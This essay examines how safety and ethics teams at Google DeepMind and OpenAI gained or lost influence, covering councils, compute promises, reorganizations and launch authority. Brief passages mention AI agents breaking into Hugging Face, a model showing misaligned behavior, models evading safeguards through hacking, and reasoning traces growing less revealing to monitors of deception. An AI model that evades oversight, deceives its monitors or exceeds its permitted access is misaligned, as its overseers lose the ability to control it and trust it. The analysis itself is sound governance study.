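Microsoft and Meta could both describe these changes as integration, with some justification, since ethics staff do better when they see a product early. But staff inside a product team also answer to the managers who set its launch date. Neither company published enough about its decisions before and after the change to show which effect was stronger. Both were also cutting costs in 2023, so they may have closed the teams to save money rather than because anyone objected to their work.

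### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, has had a much higher-ranking safety advocate in Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and is its chief artificial general intelligence (AGI) scientist. DeepMind defines AGI as an AI system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. In April 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said Legg led its AGI Safety Council. That council works alongside a broader Responsibility and Safety Council, whose tasks Google DeepMind (2025) outlined that December. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, describes two more bodies.

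| Body | What it does | Whom it advises |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Reviews new models and approves their release | None; it makes the decision |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Monitors new risks and reviews ethics and safety assessments | Teams across Google DeepMind |
| AGI Safety Council, led by Legg | Studies the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures | Google DeepMind |
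| AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors | Considers the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI | Google's management and the board of Alphabet, its parent company |

Only the Launch Review forum has formal authority over a release. The AGI Futures Council has the most powerful members, but it advises on long-term questions, such as how to spread the benefits of AGI. How much influence Legg's council has depends on how often managers follow its recommendations.

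Public decisions are hard to trace to these bodies. Before releasing Gemini 3, Google tested the model against its safety framework. It also gave early access to outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, and published a report explaining why it considered the model safe to deploy. These steps are evidence of a working process, but outsiders can't tell whether the forum demanded changes or approved what the model's developers had already decided.

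Legg's position also makes the explanations hard to separate, because he is a high-status founder and a committed leader who is close to the research. He did not rise through a promotion path for safety specialists, so his career doesn't show that such a path exists at DeepMind.

### A failed campaign inside DeepMind

*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) gives a detailed account of a staff campaign to stop Google from selling Gemini to the US military without firm limits. In February 2026 the Defense Department was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful" uses of their models. Turner, an alignment researcher, wanted Google to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

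Turner guessed that Google would not care if 100 research engineers resigned but might listen to ten people it could hardly replace, or even to one. Dean, by then Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, was the obvious candidate. About 250 employees signed a petition to him within a day or two. He signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused the department's terms. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with draft contract language and sent it to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff.

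Google signed a deal about two months after the dispute with Anthropic reached a crisis point. According to Turner, the deal did not restrict either use, and senior managers had earlier insisted that Google would not sign. Turner then resigned.

This is only Turner's side, and Turner was angry about the outcome. Turner was campaigning as an employee rather than advising through a safety council, and it is unclear whether any of the councils considered the contract. Still, the account suggests that access to a chief executive achieves little if the proposal ends up with people who have no reason to act on it. It doesn't show whether a star researcher could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave. Turner believed that Dean had not made such a threat, but could not be sure.

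### The 2026 reorganization

In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman, and Dean left to start a company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). DeepMind did not get a new chief executive. Three of its engineers told Fortune (2026) that the lab was losing some of its independence and that power was moving to Google's headquarters in California.

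Later that month, news broke that Google would move DeepMind's responsibility team, about 90 people, into its global affairs organization, bringing the team closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), some staff feared the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they worried about losing access.

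Google had done the opposite in April 2024, when it announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving its research division's responsible AI teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". If closeness helped those teams then, the 2026 move probably has a downside. The staff's fears also had a precedent in 2022, when Google put another ethics review group, RESIN, into global affairs. The news story *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that some members expected to spend more effort protecting Google than protecting consumers.

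The Columbia accident board also wanted reviewers to be independent of program managers, but it wanted them to have their own funding and the right to refuse a waiver. Moving to global affairs makes the team more independent of model developers but places it under executives who have to defend the company to governments. Safety and policy may not have been sharply divided anyway. Stanford University's undated profile *Tom Lue* describes a DeepMind vice president who oversees the legal and public policy teams as well as the frontier safety and governance teams.

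The move came only a few weeks after Hassabis's change of role, which fits the view that a team's position depends on its leaders. But both were part of a wider overhaul at a company struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, so his change of role may not have caused the move.

Legg kept his post, and in September he said AI capabilities must not get ahead of safety, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times interview. He also said a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow frontier model releases was worth considering. Legg, Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika had just launched the DeepMind Institute to study the effects of AGI.

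One of the institute's first essays, by the DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, discussed the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, which people can read to look for deception. Shah and Dragan saw a worrying decline in how much the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revealed, and they thought competition could weaken companies' incentive to reverse it. Because criticizing a rival's model is easier than delaying one's own, there would be better evidence of their influence if Google delayed a Gemini model, or made it less capable, to keep its reasoning readable.

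## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024: high rank and a budget it did not control

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, one of its two leaders, had co-founded the company, like Shane Legg at DeepMind. He was also OpenAI's chief scientist and sat on the board that could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI publicly promised the effort a fifth of its compute. What followed suggests that high internal status is not enough to give a safety team influence. Within a year both leaders had resigned, OpenAI had broken up the team, and people who knew its work said it never received most of the promised compute.

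### What OpenAI promised

Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, led the Superalignment team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans. Developers mostly teach models to behave well by having people judge their answers, but people cannot reliably judge a system much smarter than they are. The team therefore planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then run it on vast amounts of compute. It would test its methods partly by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods caught them, and it would need chips for all this work from the start.

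The company said it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted Leike calling this "not a small amount".

The promise was looser than it sounded. "Secured to date" limited it to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would shrink as a share of the total as the company bought more. It also had no schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team who said nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth.

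A rough calculation shows how far apart these readings are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that OpenAI's total compute doubled every year after July 2023. The effort's share of that total would then have been:

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 compute every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5% of the 2023 compute every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
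| 1% of the 2023 compute for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

Under the last reading, OpenAI could give the effort 1% of its compute in the first year and still say it was keeping its promise.

The team did not control the allocation either. According to Kahn, its compute came out of the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team when requests were refused, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. No published account suggests that Sutskever or Leike could overrule them.

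### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that executives routinely refused its flex requests. The team still published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising a superintelligence. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

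Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that it had received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, less than OpenAI had committed. The magazine reported this in April 2026, in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Tech Brew also reported the figure. One researcher said most of this compute was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. Leike complained to Murati, who reportedly said the commitment had never been realistic and told him to stop pressing the point.

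These accounts agree with each other, but they come mostly from unnamed people close to the team, and the same people may have spoken to both publications. Kahn's sources feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but it disputed the researchers' belief, reported in The New Yorker, that it was saving better hardware for work that made money. It is also unclear how often OpenAI refused flex requests from other research teams. If everyone was short of chips, the refusals are weaker evidence of this team's standing, though a general shortage alone would not explain so large a gap between what OpenAI promised and what the team received.

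In July 2024 five members of the US Senate (2024) wrote to Altman asking whether OpenAI would honor the 20% commitment and, if not, what percentage it was spending on safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave the company's fullest public answer. He replied that OpenAI was upholding the commitment and that it had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman made the same point in a post that NDTV reproduced.

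The reply was partly fair. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI had called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but had also said that many other teams would contribute. However, it had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and had described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate. The promise is much easier to keep if all safety work counts toward the 20%. OpenAI restated the promise to the senators but did not tell them how much compute it had used.

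### The attempt to remove Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman. Sutskever voted to fire him and told him the decision. He explained why two and a half years later, when he testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, had brought against the company. According to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever had compiled a 52-page document on Altman's alleged dishonesty, and he testified that Altman's conduct did not help any grand goal, including the creation of safe AGI. Helen Toner, who was also on the board, testified that there was no single cause, and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026). The dispute was therefore not about the Superalignment team's chips, although Sutskever did connect Altman's conduct with safety.

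Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman came back, and he returned within days. Sutskever signed their letter, and later testified that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He lost his board seat. According to Kahn's sources, he never returned to work and had no further access to the team's research, although he remained an employee until the following May.

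The directors had a stronger formal power than any safety team, but they could not enforce their decision to fire the chief executive because OpenAI's employees refused to accept it. Like the right of NASA's staff to halt an operation, the board's right had little effect in practice. The episode also shows how powerful a threat to leave can be in an open job market. The employees used that power on behalf of the chief executive, and the co-leader of the main alignment team lost his position as a result.

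Five of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting compute after November. They thought Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its share. Another source disagreed and said the shortages had been there from the beginning. Both accounts could be true if the shortages started early and got worse after November.

### The resignations of 2024

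Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. He soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and would reassign them. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its broader research.

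Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wanted to focus much more on testing the models then in development, and less on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. This may have been a sincere disagreement about research. Some prominent scientists, including Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thought that AGI was decades away and that its dangers were exaggerated. An executive who shared even some of those doubts would have had an honest reason to use scarce chips for something else.

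Later that month OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on its most important safety decisions. Altman, the chief executive, led it (Morris, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, 2024). Aebi and colleagues had found that banks did worse in the financial crisis when their risk officers reported to the chief executive, and a safety committee led by the chief executive has a similar conflict of interest. Altman left the committee in September (Morris, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, 2024).

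More people left over the summer, including John Schulman, another co-founder. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, estimated that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 people to about 16 by August. He told Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI* that the departures weren't coordinated and people were "sort of individually giving up". He said the company was pushing aside staff who focused on AGI safety, and that its communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. He thought there was "no turning back" after the board crisis, when three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats.

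The estimate is one former employee's count of a loosely defined group, made four months after he left. He could not speak for everyone who had left. If he was roughly right, the group lost almost half of its members in a few months. OpenAI meanwhile grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 the following October, so the share of staff working on AGI safety would have fallen from around 4% to around 1%.

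OpenAI's exit terms make it harder to tell how common such complaints were. Until May 2024, the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about this provision and that OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's shares. It still gave former employees a strong reason to stay quiet, and it weakened safety researchers' bargaining power, since someone who resigned in protest and said why could lose a lot of money.

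### Miles Brundage and the AGI Readiness team

Miles Brundage left in October 2024 on much friendlier terms. He had spent over six years at OpenAI and was its senior adviser for AGI readiness. His job was to tell executives and the board how prepared the company and the world were for more powerful AI. Piedmont Exedra reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on his team, later testified that the team thought about the risks of AGI and worried especially about a few companies gaining too much power.

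Brundage gave several reasons for leaving in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He had no time for some of the research he thought important, and the limits on what he could publish had "become too much", though he thought some limits were reasonable. He wanted to be, and to seem, less biased when he wrote about AI policy. He had also already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do.

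In giving that last reason, Brundage did not say that nobody had listened. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, but he doubted that OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He also encouraged people to work there and said he was glad to see it investing more in safety. The post was unusually cheerful for a resignation, and there is no good reason to read it as a veiled version of Leike's.

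It also contains some evidence of influence. Brundage credited the teams he had led with starting OpenAI's outside red-teaming program and driving its first several system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks that accompany its release. If his assessment of his own teams is accurate, people with much less rank than Sutskever changed how OpenAI released its models. Their proposals were probably easier to accept, because a report and some outside testers cost far less than a fifth of the company's chips.

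OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. The team's economists had recently become a separate group under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the other members joined various teams. Brundage arranged for some projects to go to a new Mission Alignment team under Josh Achiam. Campbell left soon afterward and told colleagues that she could not see a place at OpenAI to continue the kind of policy research she had been doing.

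### Rank without control of the chips

The Superalignment team had senior leaders who kept losing arguments over compute, which is evidence against the status explanation. From July to November 2023, Sutskever had about as much rank as anyone at OpenAI except Altman, yet the team received far less than 20%. But those four months covered only one or two quarterly budgets, and Sutskever may also have been on poor terms with Altman by then. He said he had spent a year gathering evidence against Altman, and if that was the year before Altman's firing, he had started months before OpenAI announced the team.

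The months after November suggest that Sutskever's standing did count for something. Leike was still in charge of the team and the promise had not changed, but most of Kahn's sources said that compute became harder to get once Sutskever had gone. The effect of losing him is hard to separate from the change on the board and from whatever Altman now thought of a team whose co-leader had tried to remove him. A leader's lack of commitment would also have produced much the same result.

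Sutskever fits Rosen's description of a sponsor well, because he had made his reputation by building AI models. But in Rosen's theory, a sponsor also has to use his standing to create a promotion path for younger specialists. Ten months was probably too short for that, even in a fast-moving company, and none of the team's members seem to have moved into posts that controlled compute. When Sutskever lost his position, nobody else on the team had the standing to replace him. By contrast, when William Moffett died, naval aviation had a bureau, commands reserved for aviators and another strong supporter.

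The team's failure does not refute Rosen, because the team never had the promotion path he considered essential. It also gives him little support, since a promotion path might have saved the team, but so might a written compute allocation or a chief executive who cared more about its work.

The explanation with the most direct support is that the 20% was never a real budget. There was no agreed way to measure it, the team needed permission to draw on it, and Murati reportedly said it had never been realistic. This would explain why the team was short of compute even when Sutskever had the most influence. It does not explain why things got worse after he left, unless the team had relied mainly on his personal influence to get chips from a budget that other people controlled. It seems most likely that the team both lacked a real budget and relied on his influence. NASA's safety staff had similarly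 depended on the shuttle program.

A firmer promise would have specified an amount of computing time each quarter and let Leike decide how to use it. McGrew or Murati would then have needed his consent to take any of it back. That would have constrained OpenAI more, because it could not have moved those chips to a product in a busy month.

Leike told The New Yorker that the promise was "a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI had a reason to try to keep researchers who worried about superintelligence, and their ability to leave may have helped persuade the company to announce the promise. Being able to leave did not get them the chips, perhaps because they could not easily check what they were owed until they had stayed for several months.

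### Alignment work in other teams

Kokotajlo, who was by then at odds with OpenAI's leaders, acknowledged that after the Superalignment team ended, some of its former members had moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects. Other employees had been working on the safety of current models all along. If closeness to the work matters more than rank, some of the former Superalignment members may have gained influence by joining the teams that built the models. Altman and Brockman had said they wanted "harmony of safety and capabilities", and placing alignment researchers among other researchers is one way to pursue it.

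The subject seems to have remained important at OpenAI. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote at length about aligning and monitoring AI systems in *An Alien Mind* (2026) and called for stronger safeguards. The company also became willing to spend heavily on at least one kind of safety work. In August 2026 it said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs (Constantin, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, 2026). Monitoring today's models, however, is different from the basic research that the 2023 promise was for.

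Other evidence is less encouraging. When The New Yorker asked to speak with OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, meaning work to prevent AI from destroying humanity, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The representative may not have recognized the term, but spreading researchers across a company does make their work harder to see and count. While the Superalignment team existed, Leike could at least compare its compute with the 20% OpenAI had publicly promised and complain about the difference. After May 2024 no single team could claim that 20%, and OpenAI did not publish how much compute the scattered researchers received.

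## OpenAI in 2026: safety teams placed under research

After OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team in May 2024, it still had other safety groups, including Safety Systems, which worked on alignment and tested new models for dangerous capabilities. In 2026 OpenAI rearranged these groups until all of its safety teams reported to a vice president of research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would bring safety staff into decisions earlier. Critics replied that people who work for the research organization would find it harder to delay the models it produces.

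### Three changes between February and July

In February, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported a small first change, in which the company moved the team's seven members to other teams. Altman had announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead the team, which was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Mission Alignment was much smaller than Superalignment and had no promised share of compute, so TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* is misleading when it calls the team Superalignment's successor. OpenAI did, however, describe the team's purpose as keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", as quoted in Ropek (2026), *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*.

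Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist". His seven staff went elsewhere, although his new title sounded like a promotion, and he resigned about five months later.

In spring Altman stopped overseeing safety and security directly to concentrate on raising money and building data centers. According to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which relays a report by The Information, Chen took over safety and Greg Brockman, the president, took over security. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) had already made Chen responsible for pushing "the frontier in capability and safety".

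The largest change came in July, when Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, according to a memo that WIRED's Maxwell Zeff saw. Glaese, who was already vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, told staff that week that he was leaving, and Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head. Glaese reports to Chen, according to AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*.

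| Period | Head of Safety Systems | Reports to | Managers between that post and Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until spring 2026 | Heidecke | Altman, apparently | None |
| Spring to July 2026 | Heidecke | Chen | One |
| From July 2026 | Jain | Glaese, who reports to Chen | Two |

The last column is based on the assumption that Heidecke reported directly to Altman before the spring change and that Chen still does. If Heidecke had in fact reported to Chen since 2025, the change mattered less than it seems.

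Heidecke's career counts in OpenAI's favor because it shows that a specialist could rise quickly without leaving safety work. He joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and was running Safety Systems three years later. But the path seems to have ended at that post. He and Lilian Weng, who held it before him, both left the company without moving into a job there that controlled training or launches.

Other senior safety staff left around the same time. Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year. OpenAI was losing executives of every kind as it prepared to sell shares to the public, so these exits were not necessarily a protest. The heads of revenue and applications also left, and one of Axios's sources called the departures an overdue clearing of underperforming leaders.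 Zeff reported no complaint about the merger from either Heidecke or Achiam. Still, the exits left the new structure without several people who knew how the old one worked.

### Three heads of Preparedness

The Preparedness team's history was even less settled. OpenAI created it in late 2023 to test models for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In its original Preparedness Framework, OpenAI asked the team to pull together evidence from the other teams and report regularly to a new Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff from across the company.

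The first head of Preparedness was Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning, which it called a "bigger role within the research organization". Someone who had seen the announcement told The Information that the new job looked much less prominent than the old one. A former senior employee told the newsletter Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If that is right, the head of Preparedness had real standing in 2024, yet OpenAI presented a move out of safety as a step up.

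Altman wrote that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Weng would take over "as part of unifying our safety work" (Kaur and Biswas, 2024, *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*). Candela, who had earlier led Meta's Responsible AI team, became head. In spring 2025 he left the post to become what he called an "intern" on a team that applied AI to health care. He had been a manager since 2009 and wanted to write code again.

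OpenAI did not replace him immediately. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group handled all governance. Agarwal chaired the group, whose leaders were to serve one-year terms. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a new head of Preparedness in Safety Systems. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the job paid $550,000 a year plus shares, and its duties included setting risk thresholds and deciding when a model needed more safeguards or limits on its release. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic to fill the role in February 2026.

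| Head of Preparedness | Period | Length | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | Late 2023 to July 2024 | At least seven months | Research on reasoning |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to about March 2025 | About eight months | Health care applications |
| No announced head | About March 2025 to February 2026 | Ten or eleven months | |
| Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | About five months | The implications of self-improving AI |

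The post was therefore filled for only about two-thirds of the time between December 2023 and July 2026, and nobody held it for a full year. Short tenures are common at OpenAI, whose chief revenue officer also left after eight months. But they do more harm in a job like this one, because a head of Preparedness who objects to a launch needs colleagues to trust their judgment, and earning that trust usually takes more than one or two launches.

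High pay did not make the post part of a promotion path either. Two of its three holders moved to work outside safety, and the third moved to a narrower subject. OpenAI also changed the post almost every time its holder changed, whereas the carrier commands that the US Navy reserved for aviators stayed in place as officers passed through them to higher positions.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

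In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. TNW repeated the story in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) without asking OpenAI for comment, and later added a spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

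The Financial Times and OpenAI agree on how the company divided the work. The Financial Times said senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's spokesperson described research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". Scandinaro stayed at the company, and nobody seems to have lost a job. So the disagreement is mostly about whether a group divided among subject leads, with no head of its own, still counts as a team.

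TNW's original article placed the subject leads inside the teams that ship products, but OpenAI says they all report to Jain. If OpenAI is right, they still belong to the safety organization, and the change was less drastic than the headline suggested.

OpenAI may still have lost some of its ability to spot risks that cross subjects, which include some of the worst. In the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI warns that a model that can both hack and act alone for long periods might get around its safeguards, and so weaken the company's ability to track every other risk. A cybersecurity lead and a self-improvement lead could each see half of that danger, and the head of Preparedness was the obvious person to put the halves together. Jain and the Safety Advisory Group can still do it, but Jain has many other duties and the group is a committee.

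OpenAI's own documents are also slightly out of date. In 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new laws in California and the European Union. The head of Preparedness is one of the officials who may propose changes to the framework, but the company did not say in August whether anyone still held that title.

### Who can stop a launch

Chen appointed Jain interim head of safety in July. By August OpenAI's spokesperson had dropped the word "interim", although the company does not seem to have announced a permanent appointment. The Preparedness Framework does not give the head of safety personal authority to stop a launch.

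The April 2025 version still seems to be in force, although ConductAtlas (2026) found that OpenAI had stopped featuring it on its safety page by August 19. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. Staff first run automated tests for dangerous abilities and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing before the group can tell. If it has crossed one, a second report describes the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger protections. "OpenAI Leadership", presumably Altman or someone acting for him, can accept or reject the recommendation.

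The framework has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, such as one that could help an expert create a dangerous new pathogen, needs them even during development. OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards would be adequate at the Critical level, and it promised to halt further development of such a model until it had.

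This promise is the closest the framework comes to an automatic stop, but someone still has to judge that a model has reached the threshold. Here the Safety Advisory Group does more than advise. It approves the descriptions of each danger on which the thresholds are based, and it makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a doubtful case. The independent authority proposed for NASA would have had a similar power, but it would also have controlled waivers, while OpenAI's group can only advise on them. The group has also committed to making its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

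The board's Safety and Security Committee is above the executives and oversees these decisions. When Altman left the committee in September 2024, OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. For models sold in Europe, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee the largest risks. Neither body reports to Chen, so the July merger did not change the strongest formal checks on a launch. But both bodies are limited by their reliance on what executives and staff tell them.

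Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, addressed their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the board committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The researchers chose these bodies because they held "oversight responsibility for safety", and also asked for clearer internal rules. Outsiders would have trouble judging the Safety Advisory Group because OpenAI did not name its members in the framework and does not seem to have said who took over after Agarwal, its chair in 2025, left the company.

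### The case for integration

Chen's argument for the merger starts from speed. He wrote in the memo that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", that this had shortened release cycles, and that safety work had become harder to coordinate. For example, a hypothetical safety review that takes three weeks after training ends would use up about 12% of a six-month release cycle but half of a six-week cycle. A company on the shorter cycle would have to slow down, shorten the review or do more of the work during training. In April 2025 the Financial Times had already reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days, though a spokesperson told Obsolete that its practices were still rigorous.

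Chen told WIRED that safety staff needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. An earlier role lets them make requests that are easier to grant. Before or during training, they can ask for different data or for training to reward different behavior. Once the model is finished, they can ask for filters, which leave the underlying problem in place, or for a delay, which everyone else will resent. Ethics staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues had also found product teams more willing to listen early on.

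Some problems are also very hard to fix late. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the same week as the reorganization and acknowledged that it showed worrying kinds of misaligned behavior compared with earlier models. A model picks up much of its behavior during training, so the people who run the training can best change it. OpenAI's own framework requires safeguards during development for the most dangerous models, and an inspector who sees only finished models would be too late to apply that rule.

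The Superalignment team had to ask a vice president of research for extra chips, and Glaese is a vice president of research. If that role includes a say in allocating chips, the merger might help alignment experiments more than the promise of 20% of compute did.

TNW adds that colleagues can file warnings with a central safety team and then forget them. The people who assess a model may also know less about it than the people who built it. If Chen is right, a safety team could argue less with researchers and change more of their work.

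### The case for separation

The main argument against the merger is that Chen now has two jobs that can conflict. He is responsible for producing better models and, through Glaese, for the people who judge whether those models are safe. An objection from the cybersecurity lead has to pass through Jain, Glaese and Chen before it reaches Altman, and any of them might soften it without meaning to. Bank risk officers who reported to the chief executive may have had a similar problem, though that evidence came from very few banks. According to TNW's summary, critics of the merger think a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product.

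Glaese's position creates a further conflict. As head of alignment, Glaese is responsible for the methods meant to make models behave well, while the safety teams now under the same leadership test whether the models do. A bad result would reflect poorly on Glaese's work. A conscientious person might still report it promptly, but companies usually keep auditors independent of the people who prepare the accounts so that accurate reporting doesn't depend on anyone's conscience.

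Research leaders have a large part in deciding how fast OpenAI trains new models, but in the passages WIRED quoted, Chen treated the pace as something the safety teams had to adapt to. A safety leader with independent standing could have replied that training should slow down if safety work could not keep up.

These are good arguments, but they tend to exaggerate how independent the teams were before. Until spring the teams answered to Altman, who also had to raise money for the company. In 2026 they lost direct access to the person who makes the final decision, which matters because an objection made in person is harder to ignore than a summary passed up through three levels of management. But this is a smaller loss than the move from independence to subordination that some critics describe.

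A company can also place most of its safety staff among researchers and keep a few reviewers elsewhere, much as NASA does with its technical authority. OpenAI has the beginnings of such a system. In November 2026 it began letting four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Chen does not control these assessors' careers, so they are independent of the research organization. They still depend on OpenAI because they need its permission to keep working there.

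### Evidence that would settle the argument

Both sides expect launch delays to become rarer, so counting them would not show who is right. Delays could become rarer because safety staff fix problems during training, or because they have given up objecting.

If integration works, OpenAI should be able to point to training runs that it made smaller, postponed or redesigned because of something a safety researcher said, and it should find most serious problems before anyone else does. If the research organization has absorbed the safety teams, there will be few such changes, and outside assessors or users will keep finding dangers that the company missed or played down in its reports.

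OpenAI already has some of the evidence. Its framework promises to record what staff report to the Safety Advisory Group and how the group reasons, and employees can ask for a summary. Publishing how often leaders rejected the group's advice before and after July 2026 would help, though a group that expects to be overruled may recommend only what executives will accept. Comparing the staff's first drafts with the final recommendations would be more useful, because it would show any objections that were dropped in between.

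OpenAI slowed some of its training in August, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. This shows the merged organization could still hold back a model, but the Hugging Face break-in had just put the whole company under pressure, and TNW notes that OpenAI did not say who made the decision. A better test of safety teams' influence would be a delay that one of them requested when there had been no recent incident and a competitor was about to release something better.

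### Vice president of research and safety

The new title may raise the safety function or subordinate it, depending partly on whose job one looks at. Glaese, the head of alignment, now runs both research and safety teams, a post OpenAI did not have before. Under Rosen's theory, this would be a gain, because the most respected jobs at an AI lab are in research.

But Glaese was already a vice president of research before July, so OpenAI gave a research executive more teams to manage rather than promoting a head of safety into research. For the head of Safety Systems, the change was effectively a demotion, because within a few months the post went from apparently reporting to Altman to being two managers below him. Titles are a poor guide here anyway, as Achiam's showed.

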